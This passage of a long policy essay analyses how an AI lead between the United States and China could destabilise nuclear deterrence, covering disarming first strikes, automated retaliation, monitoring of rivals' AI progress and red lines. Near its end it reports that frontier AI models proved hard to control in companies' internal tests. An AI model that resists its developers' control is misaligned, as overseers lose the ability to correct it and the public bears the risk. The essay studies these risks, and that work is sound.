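The leader may not want to bind itself. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will keep favouring faster development until countries can coordinate on the basis of a shared understanding of the dangers. In such a race, the leader could see every chip in escrow and every limit on its models as helping its competitor. Rivals might also use the threat of war to extract commitments that go far beyond respect for their sovereignty.

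Patell and Guest answer that restraint is in the leader's own interest, since a preventive war would do it severe harm even if it won. They point out that at times during the Cold War the United States shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war with the Soviet Union. But it kept those forces and could still have used them. Giving a foreign country the power to destroy its AI chips would be a considerably larger concession.

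### How much reassurance would be enough

Patell and Guest's strongest argument is that the leader may not need to convince a rival completely of its restraint. The rival may already be unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that it would use one to dominate others. Each of these doubts makes waiting seem less dangerous. Restraint then only has to reduce the remaining danger enough that war no longer seems worthwhile.

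Their inequality shows roughly how much this helps. In the earlier example, the lagging state attacked if it saw more than a 20% chance of being trampled. If it is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, the leader must persuade it that the chance of misuse is no more than 20%. If it sees a 70% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 70% chance that the leader will get it if so, the combined chance is 49%, and it can tolerate a 41% chance of misuse. If it puts both at 50%, it can tolerate an 80% chance of misuse. Ordinary diplomacy and a few institutional checks might be enough in the last case, whereas the first might require something like escrow.

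The model also assumes that a preventive war would definitely stop the leader. If war had only a 50% chance of working, the tolerable chance of being trampled would double to 40%. But a lagging state also has options less damaging to itself than war. If it lost only 2 from sabotage, and sabotage also had a 50% chance of working, it would act whenever it saw more than a 4% chance of being trampled. Reassurance good enough to prevent a war could therefore fail to prevent sabotage, which might still escalate.

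If rivals expect the leader's advantage to be temporary, the promise has to last only until they catch up or gain some other source of strength. Escrow for a fixed number of years could then be enough, though it would be useless against a permanent advantage.

These doubts could disappear quickly if AI progress accelerated. A rival unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible might be convinced by seeing a few new weapons, and the leader would then need to offer much stronger guarantees. Some of those guarantees depend on hardware that would take years to develop, so a leader that waited until its rivals were badly frightened would probably be too late.

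## Would nuclear forces survive a rival's lead in AI?

How much reassurance a lagging state needs depends on what the leader could do to it, and nuclear weapons are the main limit on that. A lagging state with a secure second strike can still threaten the leader with ruin, but it has less reason to, because the leader can't conquer it or dictate terms on the matters it cares about most. A state that expects to lose its second strike has a strong reason to make threats and limited time to make them. An arsenal that works today but that its owner expects to be useless in three years may therefore be the most dangerous kind.

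In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even explosive economic growth from AI would not let the leader take over a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, decided by size, strength and skill, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of escalation. A weaker state that cares more can therefore outbid a stronger one. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon expects an outcome like the one in the earlier bargaining example, where nuclear forces preserved a 40% share for the lagging state, so a deliberate war made no sense.

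Even if a lagging state's nuclear forces survived, the leader in AI would gain a good deal. Goldstein and Salib point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that nuclear threats are believable only when the stakes are high enough, which is why the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. A state that lost the AI race but kept its arsenal could probably defend its own territory, but it might lose proxy wars and much of its influence abroad. A lagging state with a secure second strike therefore has no fear of conquest, but it has other reasons to resent the leader's progress.

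### What a disarming attack would have to do

Strategists call an attack that destroys a rival's whole arsenal a "splendid first strike". In *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined whether AI could make one possible. They explained their reasoning at length on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. An attacker could destroy the rival's weapons, cut communications between its leaders and their forces, or shoot down the missiles it fires in retaliation. None of these is likely to work perfectly, so the attacker would probably need all three.

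Missile submarines are the hardest targets. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that submarines have sometimes collided. AI might combine faint signals from sonar, from sensors that detect the magnetic effect of a steel hull, and from satellites that look for wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow whatever the sensors found. But the submarines' owner can play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers or, as an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests, use drones that imitate one. Russia and China can also keep their submarines close to home, inside their own sensor networks. Fearon relays a suggestion to move them to Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of any enemy navy.

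Winter-Levy says that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for periods between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through a narrow gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But the US never came close to being able to launch a first strike that would have left the Soviet Union unable to retaliate. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one submarine might have gained very little.

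Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. Machine learning is well suited to finding them, because the search involves spotting patterns in an enormous volume of satellite images and intercepted signals. Even narrowing the search area helps an attacker, who then needs fewer warheads to cover it. However, the countermeasures are cheap. Either country can hang netting over roads, build decoys, and move the trucks at night or under cloud. In a crisis, it could also attack the satellites.

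An attacker knows where the missile silos are, but it must hit them almost directly before the missiles launch. A defender can launch on warning, which means firing as soon as its sensors detect an attack. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that launching on warning may be too slow. Missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a reply.

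Attacks on command systems could further delay an order to retaliate. Winter-Levy thinks AI-assisted hacking is the most plausible way for AI to threaten these systems, and the hardest to assess. Nuclear states run many separate networks, some with little digital equipment, and a few command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. An attacker also can't rehearse on the real networks, because the target might mistake the rehearsal for the start of a war. Even a successful attack on the command system might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that Britain no longer exists. The letter may order the commander to retaliate.

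The attacker would then have to shoot down whatever survived. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each of 11 incoming warheads, and the misses were independent, it would stop all 11 about 63% of the time. AI could help defenders tell warheads from decoys, but building more decoys is usually cheaper than building more interceptors. A state could also retaliate without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia.

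### The arithmetic of a near-perfect attack

Suppose an attacker neutralises each of 200 warheads with probability 0.99, by whatever means, and that the outcomes are independent. On average 200 × 0.01 = 2 warheads survive. The chance that none survives is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134

or about 13%. For a 90% chance of complete success, the attacker could afford to fail with only about one warhead in 1,900. To be 95% confident that its failure rate was that low, it would need about 5,700 realistic trials without a single failure. No state can practise destroying a rival's nuclear forces even once.

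Real outcomes would not be independent, and the correlation between them can raise or lower the 13% considerably. For instance, warheads travel in groups. Suppose the 200 were on ten submarines, with 20 on each, and the attacker destroyed each submarine with probability 0.99. Two warheads would still survive on average, but the chance that none did would rise to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If this attack failed, though, at least 20 warheads would survive instead of one or two.

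A defender can also lower the chance that an attack destroys every warhead. Suppose it picks two of its 200 warheads at random and hides them where the attacker can't reach them, and the attacker destroys the rest. Each warhead still has a 99% chance of being destroyed, and two still survive on average, but the attack never destroys them all.

A single mistake could also spoil the whole operation. Suppose the first case holds 95% of the time, and in the other 5% the defender gets a warning and launches half its warheads. The chance of complete success barely changes, but the average number of surviving warheads more than triples. Better tracking of individual weapons could never raise the chance of success above 95%, because it would not prevent the warning.

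| Assumption | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 200 independent warheads | 2 | 13% |
| Ten submarines with 20 warheads each | 2 | 90% |
| Two warheads hidden at random, the rest destroyed | 2 | 0% |
| Independent, with a 5% chance that half are launched on warning | 6.9 | 13% |

The value of missile defence also depends on these links. Suppose interceptors had a 90% chance of stopping each surviving warhead, independently of the others. If the warheads also survived independently, the interceptors would raise the chance that nothing gets through from 13% to about 82%. If the survivors came 20 at a time from one submarine, they would raise it only from 90% to 92%.

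An attacker might accept some nuclear retaliation. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute among nuclear specialists over whether destroying only part of a rival's arsenal is worthwhile. Most academics hold that destroying 90% of a large arsenal is nearly pointless, since the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. How much damage is tolerable is a political judgement, and leaders who cared less about their own civilians would need a smaller technical advantage before an attack looked worthwhile.

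### The forces of 2026

In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimated that the nine nuclear-armed states had 9,745 warheads available for use in January 2026. They estimated that Russia had about 4,400 of these and China about 620, and that Russia and the United States together had about 83%, which implies roughly 3,700 for the United States.

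| State | Warheads available for use | Left if an attack neutralised 90% | Left if it neutralised 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 | 440 | 44 |
| United States | about 3,700 | 370 | 37 |
| China | about 620 | 62 | 6 |

These totals overstate what each state could fire at short notice. Only 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China keeps most of its warheads apart from their launchers, and Kristensen and Korda think it may have deployed up to 34. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) adds that Xi Jinping is unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times, given his purge of senior officers. China's arsenal is therefore probably the most exposed of the three to a surprise attack in peacetime.

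China is quickly expanding and upgrading its nuclear forces. The Pentagon reports that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. China has also been refitting its submarines with longer-range missiles, building more submarines, developing a new class, and working on an early-warning system. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though far fewer warheads.

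The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues consider this growth feasible but uncertain, and note that in 1984 American defence intelligence projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. In 2020 the Pentagon still put the number in the low 200s.

The two largest nuclear powers are replacing nearly all of their nuclear forces, and both are behind schedule. America's Sentinel missile is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost estimate, so the Minuteman III will have to stay in service until at least 2050. The first Columbia-class submarine will be about 17 months late. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late, and most of its test launches have failed. Russia has had more success with its nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, which it says flew 14,000 kilometres in October 2025. Kristensen and Korda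 think it is still several years from deployment.

Delays like these suggest that a threatened state may adapt too slowly. They are equally good reason to doubt that the leader could build a vast new system of sensors and interceptors on time, unless AI changes how defence contractors work.

### Why disarmament may stay out of reach

Fearon complains that debates about advanced AI can turn into Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go. One person says an AI could hack a rival's nuclear command system, and another replies that the rival can disconnect the system from outside networks. The first then says the AI could brainwash the system's operators. Fearon has no answer to that, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in a world where it was possible. If an AI could do anything, there would be no policy worth discussing,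 so Fearon asks what even a superintelligence could not do.

An advanced AI could not break the laws of physics. Nor could it predict a choice made by a secret coin toss, so a defender can protect some of its forces by moving them at random. Above all, it would struggle to estimate the chance of success in an untried operation with thousands of uncertain steps. Simulations might improve, but without real tests it would be very hard to know whether they had. Fearon draws here on RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the necessary sensor data may be computationally intractable for any machine. Winter-Levy is not sure the problem is that hard.

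The defender's countermeasures matter as much as the limits on AI. A defender doesn't need to match the leader's technology to build decoys, disperse its weapons or find another way to deliver them. These measures don't have to be sure to work, because an attacker needs to be almost certain of success and they only have to create enough doubt to prevent that. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with 100% certainty. The president might well doubt it, and even one who believed it would have to launch hundreds or thousands of warheads based on an untested prediction.

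The Modern War Institute essay adds that AI might help conceal forces as much as it helps find them. It could insert false images into a satellite feed, corrupt the data that detection systems rely on, or produce convincing fakes of officers in the chain of command. The essay predicts that AI will speed up the old contest between concealment and detection, and that any lead will be brief and hard to measure while it lasts.

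The defender's countermeasures work best when it has time to adapt. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened state adapts. If it does, that state faces a window of vulnerability. The leader could open such a window without any visible sign by getting better at analysing intelligence it already collects, whereas a rival could see it building new missile defences. Even then, the leader would have to test its system, rewrite its plans and persuade its own officials, which usually takes much longer than a technical breakthrough. Winter-Levy and Lalwani nevertheless think a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion, and they want governments to prepare for one even if it seems unlikely.

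### Pimpale's estimate of two to five years

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, agrees that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today, but thinks the obstacle is cost rather than physics. The paper uses a Cold War idea, the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the lagging state still paid $1 million for a missile, the ratio would reverse. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI could gain a disarming capability within two to five years.

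The scenario is set in the mid-2030s and does not require superintelligence. It assumes that AI handles almost all routine office work and most programming. This may be cautious, since by late 2026 AI agents often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Only the United States and China could attempt the plan. It would work best as a surprise in peacetime, when the defender's trucks and bombers and most of its submarines are at known bases. The attacker would then have to find only the few submarines at sea. It would rely on missile defence, including about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, to stop anything that survived.

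The forecast depends on very large savings. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28–48% of their spending, and sales, legal and administrative work takes another 21–22%. Producing what they sell takes the remaining 31–51%. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require production to become about 68–80% cheaper.

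Pimpale replies, in effect, that much of production is also desk work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. That makes big savings plausible, but a tenfold fall in cost without better robots still looks optimistic.

Comparing the price of one interceptor with the price of one missile also makes defence look cheaper than it is. Interceptors in orbit keep moving, so most of them are out of range when a missile takes off. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the same question, estimates that reliably stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors. At $100,000 each, these would cost over $160 million. The same interceptors could also stop single missiles launched from other places, but a state could fire many missiles from one area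 at once. If the number of interceptors needed grows in proportion to the number of missiles, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 Hwasong-18s fired this way, and fewer missiles if they climb faster. That might be enough if a first strike had already destroyed nearly all of the other side's missiles, but it would not be enough if many had survived.

The leader would also have to decide whether to hide the system. Building it openly might frighten the rival into submission without a war, but would give the rival years to respond. If the leader disguised it, perhaps as data centres in space, a single spy could ruin the plan. Pimpale thinks the leader could answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next, but concedes that maintaining the ability to retaliate is usually much easier than defending against retaliation.

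The two-to-five-year figure is one analyst's qualitative judgement about technical feasibility, made without access to secret information, and it doesn't specify how big a "sufficient" lead is. It is most useful as a warning that a state could be too late if it took four years to notice the danger and start adapting. Sentinel has been delayed by at least that long.

### Whether arsenals only buy time

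*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is closer to Fearon on the near future than its conclusion suggests. It considers it unlikely that an attacker could disarm a major power just by finding and destroying its weapons, and it expects missile defences to take years to build. A first strike combined with defences might work if the technological lead were large enough, but the attacker would still take a huge risk. The essay's main claim is that an arsenal gives its owner time to invest in better protection, and that a state with no AI industry of its own can't make good use of that time.

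The forecasts therefore differ by country. China would probably keep its deterrent, because it could use its own AI to modernise its industry and protect its forces. Each year that the United States was too unsure to attack would give China more time to improve those forces. Russia has far more warheads but very little AI, so the essay expects its economy and armed forces to become obsolete eventually. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier still to disarm or overwhelm.

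The leader might not have to attack, because it could make a series of demands, each too small to justify nuclear war, while using propaganda and deniable sabotage to weaken its rival. Fearon's auction suggests that the rival could refuse demands that affected its vital interests, but that helps less against a long series of lesser ones. The essay acknowledges that this strategy is dangerous because nobody knows where a government will draw the line, and even a minor provocation might cross it.

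The forecast about Russia has a precedent in the Soviet Union, which the United States outspent and never defeated in war. That is a reason to take the forecast seriously, though the economic strain of the arms race was only part of why the Soviet Union collapsed. North Korea is evidence against it. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea and still can't make it do much that it doesn't want to. But China supplies North Korea with coal and food, and a state facing a rival with a lead in AI might not have a patron like that.

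Even if nuclear arsenals only delay a lagging state's decline, that could be enough to prevent a war, since a gradual decline gives states time to renegotiate. A state whose arsenal delayed its decline by 20 years might still end up subordinate, but for most of those years it would have little reason to start a war to avoid that.

### What leaders believe about the balance

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that leaders in a crisis act on their own estimate of the balance, which may be badly wrong. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent. Rendall and colleagues agree that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to launch.

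According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983, during the Cold War, found that under generous assumptions the new MX missile might let the United States destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes VRYAN, a computer program the Soviet Union built to assess the risk of an American first strike. Neither the study nor the program could establish what would have happened in a real attack, but each could have affected how safe a government felt.

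If the leading state is unsure whether its attack would work, it has a good reason not to try it. But its rival, unsure whether its own forces would survive, could still be too frightened to wait. To reassure the rival, the leading state would have to convince it that these doubts were real, and boasting about new weapons would make that harder. Lalwani therefore advises governments to be careful with talk of racing to build a wonder weapon.

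Fearon thinks a planned attack out of the blue is unlikely, since few political aims would justify the risk. The greater danger is that in an intense crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike. Fearon's main remedy is to make second-strike forces more robust.

### Pressure to launch early

A government that trusts its forces to survive can afford to ignore a doubtful warning. Let a be its confidence that a warning of nuclear attack is real, W what it loses by waiting if the attack is real, and M what it loses by launching at a false alarm. Launching at once looks better when

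a × W > (1 − a) × M

which is the same as a > M / (M + W). Set M at 100. If the government's forces are secure and waiting would cost it only 5, it should launch only when it is more than 95% sure. If waiting would lose it most of its arsenal, at a cost of 50, the threshold falls to 67%. The invented numbers leave out moral restraint, which might stop a leader from launching at any level of confidence, but they do show why vulnerable forces make false alarms more dangerous. AI could add to the problem if attackers used it to corrupt sensor data, because a government would then have to decide faster with less reliable information.

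SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that doubts about second-strike forces could push a state to launch on warning, add new kinds of weapons or automate more of its nuclear system. Goldstein and Salib think states might also let more people order a launch, so that an assassination could not prevent retaliation. They imagine a state threatening to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own remote territory, which no missile defence could stop.

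Each of these steps would make the deterrent harder to defeat and an accident more likely. Winter-Levy gives more ordinary examples. A missile truck that drives faster is harder to find but more likely to crash, and a commander who avoids radio contact is harder to locate but harder to recall.

This trade-off is unusually clear for China. Keeping warheads away from missiles makes an accidental or unauthorised launch very unlikely, but it leaves the force more vulnerable to a surprise attack. If China put warheads on its new silo missiles and prepared to launch on warning, a first strike against it would become less attractive. But a false alarm could then start a war, and American planners might think China was preparing to attack.

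### Automated retaliation

The most extreme way to guarantee retaliation is to automate the order to launch. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, often known as the "Dead Hand", to retaliate if an attack killed or cut off its leaders. According to the Modern War Institute, Russia has reportedly kept it. North Korea declared in 2022 that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately".

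The argument for automation is that a state has little to gain from killing the other side's leaders if retaliation will follow anyway. *Out of the Loop Again* explains that shorter warning times strengthen this argument and that AI might also make early-warning systems more accurate, but notes that very few scholars favour automating nuclear use. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz in which automated nuclear threats could be more credible because they reduced human control. This follows the logic of brinkmanship, since automation removes the chance that a leader will lose their nerve at the last moment. However, reduced control also means that nobody may be able to stop the machine when its sensors are wrong.

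Greater credibility would help a state deter a nuclear attack, but it wouldn't do much to stop a rival's AI programme. Programmers could tell an automated system to respond to nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with the capital. They would find it much harder to define an unacceptable advance in AI research, and the leading state would have little reason to believe that anyone had trusted a machine to recognise one and respond.

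AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate the decision to launch nuclear weapons to AI, partly because AI systems have too little relevant data to learn from and adversaries could fool them. It presents arms races, miscalculation and pressure from AI to decide quickly as greater concerns. Kristensen and Korda report that, as far as outsiders can tell, AI in nuclear command systems is mainly used for supporting work, such as maintenance planning, training and routine monitoring.

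A promise to keep people in control may still allow a lot of automation. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that nuclear states have no agreed definition of a "human in the loop" and no way to enforce one. An official who has a few minutes to approve a machine's recommendation is formally in control but may have little chance to question it. Horowitz (2026) expects states to take more risks of this kind the less they trust their second-strike forces. If so, a state that leads in AI and wants its rival to keep careful human control over its nuclear weapons has a reason to leave that rival confident that those weapons would survive an attack.

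## Could a state see a rival's decisive lead coming?

A lagging state has to make its threats while it can still stop the leader. Before it loses that ability, it must notice what the leader is doing, convince its own officials, choose a demand and leave the leader time to comply. It may attack a harmless project if it moves too early, but if it waits for proof, the leader may already have a weapon the lagging state can't resist.

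### What there is to watch

Computing power is the easiest thing to watch, because the largest data centres are hard to hide and a government can try to track who buys advanced chips. But it can't tell from a satellite image whether the chips are being used to train a new model, run experiments that AI agents designed, or answer customers' questions.

Better algorithms leave almost no physical trace. They let a developer do more with the chips it already has, and a rival may learn of them only through spies or when the developer publishes.

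The share of AI research that AI does is probably the most important sign of an intelligence explosion, and among the hardest to measure. Suppose AI does a share f of the work in no time at all, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes

1 / (1 − f)

times as fast as before. That is twice as fast when AI does half the work, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. Real gains would be smaller, since experiments also take computing time, but the last few percentage points would still matter enormously. From outside, a laboratory at 90% might look much like one at 99%.

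Military use of AI is partly visible through procurement. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. It found that the military was seeking AI for decision support, better sensors and the merging of data from many sources. Such requests show what officers want, which may differ from what works, and a government is unlikely to publish requests for secret weapons. *Artificial Eyes*, from the security company Recorded Future, drew on similar material, including patents and military journals, and warned that Chinese counterintelligence could use generative AI to make open sources less valuable.

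| What to watch | What outsiders can see | What usually takes spies |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Buildings, power supply, some chip purchases | What the chips are running |
| Algorithms | Published papers, released models | Methods a developer keeps to itself |
| Share of research done by AI | Company statements | How much people still direct the work |
| Military use | Tenders, patents | Secret programmes, and whether the tools work |

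### Arnold's case that observation will fail

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that MAIM requires rivals to observe each other far better than they are likely to. Arnold thinks Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang focus too much on computing power, chips and data centres, when new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter as much.

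Arnold's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent considerably less than American developers spent on their leading models and had needed much less infrastructure, partly because of better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said this surprised them. The example is good evidence that counting chips can mislead, but weaker evidence that a state would miss a decisive lead, because DeepSeek was catching up with the leaders. However, Washington found out because DeepSeek released its model, and a developer seeking dominance would have strong reason not to release its own.

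A laboratory might also make a breakthrough and use it before rivals clearly understood what had happened. Rivals would also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories building frontier models, some with several sites, and more in Europe. AI might eventually help inspectors track scattered projects, but Arnold points out that the tools did not yet exist and might arrive too late.

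A spy who learns how far a rival's AI project has got may also steal its methods, so the rival can't easily tell monitoring from an attempt to win the race. The rival will tighten its secrecy in response. To avoid sabotage, it might also spread false information to look less advanced than it is, which would make the spying state's estimates less accurate.

These difficulties can cause both false positives and false negatives. In Arnold's example of a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage what it believes is a bid for superintelligence, but China is planning a national cloud-computing service. A false negative would be the United States failing to notice that China had adopted a powerful new model design.

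Some invented numbers show why false positives could be common. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival is close to a decisive lead. An intelligence service's warning signs appear 90% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't. If the signs appear, the chance that the danger is real is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.155

or about 16%. Most alarms would be false simply because the danger is rare. A government might act on one anyway. By the rule given earlier for missile warnings, and assuming that an attack would work, striking looks better than waiting if domination would cost more than about 5.4 times as much as a mistaken attack. A government that expected to lose its independence might well think so.

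Arnold adds that each side can follow this reasoning from the other's position. If the leader expects its rival to attack on suspicion, it has a reason to strike first, and the rival can foresee that too.

### The reply about spies and buildings

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead states to escalate too early or by mistake. They reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem, and that the talks and inspections they propose would reduce it. They also think states can already see a good deal, since data centres are hard to bury and laboratories' security is lax.

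The point about buildings covers only one row of the table, so states would need espionage to learn the rest. Delaney also expects China to be able to follow technical work inside American projects. Arnold partly agrees but thinks the United States has the harder task, because Chinese companies must help their government when asked and the authorities in a closed society have more ways to watch for spies. Chinese companies release many models openly, which helps, but this reveals little about the models they keep private.

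This imbalance makes observation more promising if the United States leads, because China would need the warning and can see more of its rival's AI development than the United States can. If China led, the United States might have to decide with much less information, and would run a higher risk of missing a real danger or imagining one.

A government with good spies may still fail to foresee a rival's decisive lead. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence. The doubters could dismiss accurate reports of American progress. Predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is also much harder than finding out how far its development has got. Stolen test results might show that a model had become much better at research, but not whether it would lead to a way of finding submarines.

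### A line that the leader never clearly crosses

Even a perfectly informed government would need to decide when to act. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is a distinct event, AI progress mostly consists of larger training runs, better algorithms and slightly more capable agents, each of which may look much like what came before. Delaney describes how the United States could use "salami-slicing tactics", adding computing capacity and enlarging training runs so gradually that China would never have an obvious moment to intervene.

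Hendrycks and Khoja would draw a red line at an intelligence recursion, in which AI does the research without people, though Delaney thinks even this line is quite fuzzy. A developer could keep a few people in the process and say it had not crossed the line, but in the simple formula above, research is already 100 times as fast when AI does 99% of the work.

Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without an exact threshold. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. Courts also enforce laws that require people to behave "reasonably". They accept that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold. If talks fail to make the thresholds clearer, they argue, a first, limited act of sabotage would show the leading state that it had gone too far.

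Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft and drones near NATO countries. Nobody has defined exactly what would make NATO countries shoot one down, but Russia is probably more cautious than it would be if it knew they never would.

An ambiguous red line can even deter better than a precise one. Suppose a leader can take ten steps forward, each worth 1 to it, and would lose 15 if it were sabotaged. If its rival announces that it will attack at the tenth step, the leader can safely take nine. If the leader knows only that the attack is equally likely to come at any of the ten steps, the first step carries a 10% risk and an expected loss of 1.5. That is more than the step is worth, and the risk grows with each further step, so the leader stays where it is.

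Ambiguity works only if the leader believes that a line exists. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival would ever attack, the first step carries an expected loss of 0.9, so the leader takes it but stops after the second. If it puts that chance at 30%, it takes all ten. A lagging state that chooses ambiguity therefore needs a reputation for acting, which it may not have before its first attack. The example gives every step the same value. If the last one brought a decisive advantage, the leader would accept more risk to reach it.

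The comparisons with aircraft and power grids also leave out Arnold's problem. Radar shows a NATO government where a drone is, and everyone notices a blackout, so the only doubt is about the response. In AI, the lagging state may also not know what the leader has done. If the leader expects to cross the line undetected, an ambiguous threat won't deter it.

### Weeks, years or decades

How much it helps to see a rival's lead coming depends on how fast the decisive stage goes. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis argued that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. They reply that most projections put it at months to years, which they consider plenty of time. Arnold doubts that espionage and sabotage could keep up with the fastest case, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured in "minutes, hours, or days".

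A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose a government needs six months: two to confirm what it has seen, two to decide on a response, one to prepare its threat, and one for the leading state to comply. Whether it has that long depends on how long the jump to superintelligence takes and when the first clear sign appears.

| Length of the jump | Time left if the sign comes a third of the way through | Time left if it comes two-thirds of the way through |
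|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 18 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 20 years | over 13 years | nearly 7 years |

If the jump takes weeks, a government that waits for it will be too late, however good its spies are. It would have to act on signs of preparation, such as a build-up of computing power or agents starting to do research well. Hendrycks and Khoja allow for this and say that inspection could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins. But many ordinary projects also involve large data centres and capable agents, so acting on these signs would produce more false alarms.

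If the jump takes months to years, whether the government has time to act depends on how quickly it recognises the danger. In the example, it has six months to spare if it understands the early signs and none if it doesn't. Delaney thinks this would probably give China time to notice. A large algorithmic breakthrough could still catch China unprepared, though that would be surprising given how steady progress has been.

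If AI progress took decades, a lagging state would have ample warning of a rival's lead. The warning might be unnecessary, because if progress is slow enough, the lagging state can keep copying the leader, who may never gain a decisive advantage. The leader's small steps would be hardest to resist in this case, since no particular year would seem like the time to risk a war, and each government could leave the problem to the next.

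### What outsiders knew in late 2026

Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford and Delaney thought the United States and China were probably only months apart in 2025. In late 2026 the best models anyone could download were Chinese, but were still some months behind the strongest public American models. President Trump told reporters in May that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", according to Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). He was explaining why he had called off an executive order on AI, and was making a political claim rather than an estimate.

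A gap of some months is uncertain even as a description of public models, because one country may be further behind in some tasks than in others. It also leaves out the models that developers keep to themselves. Let g be the gap between the two countries' public models, and let u and c be how far the best internal American and Chinese models are ahead of the public ones. The real gap is

g + u − c

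If g is six months, and u and c could each be between zero and six months, the real gap could be between zero and a year. China has no reason to panic if there is no gap, but a one-year gap might be close to decisive if automated research were speeding up.

The hidden part of the gap has become more important. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It also reported that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved hard to control in internal tests. The story drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. It gives no figure for u, and employees who worry about a model may tend to stress its power, but it makes a value near zero hard to believe.

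Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did, rivals could no longer follow American progress by testing new models as they were released. A pause in releases could mean that research had stalled, that the companies were being careful, or that they were secretly racing ahead. Beijing would have to guess which, and might mistake a safety decision for a bid for dominance.

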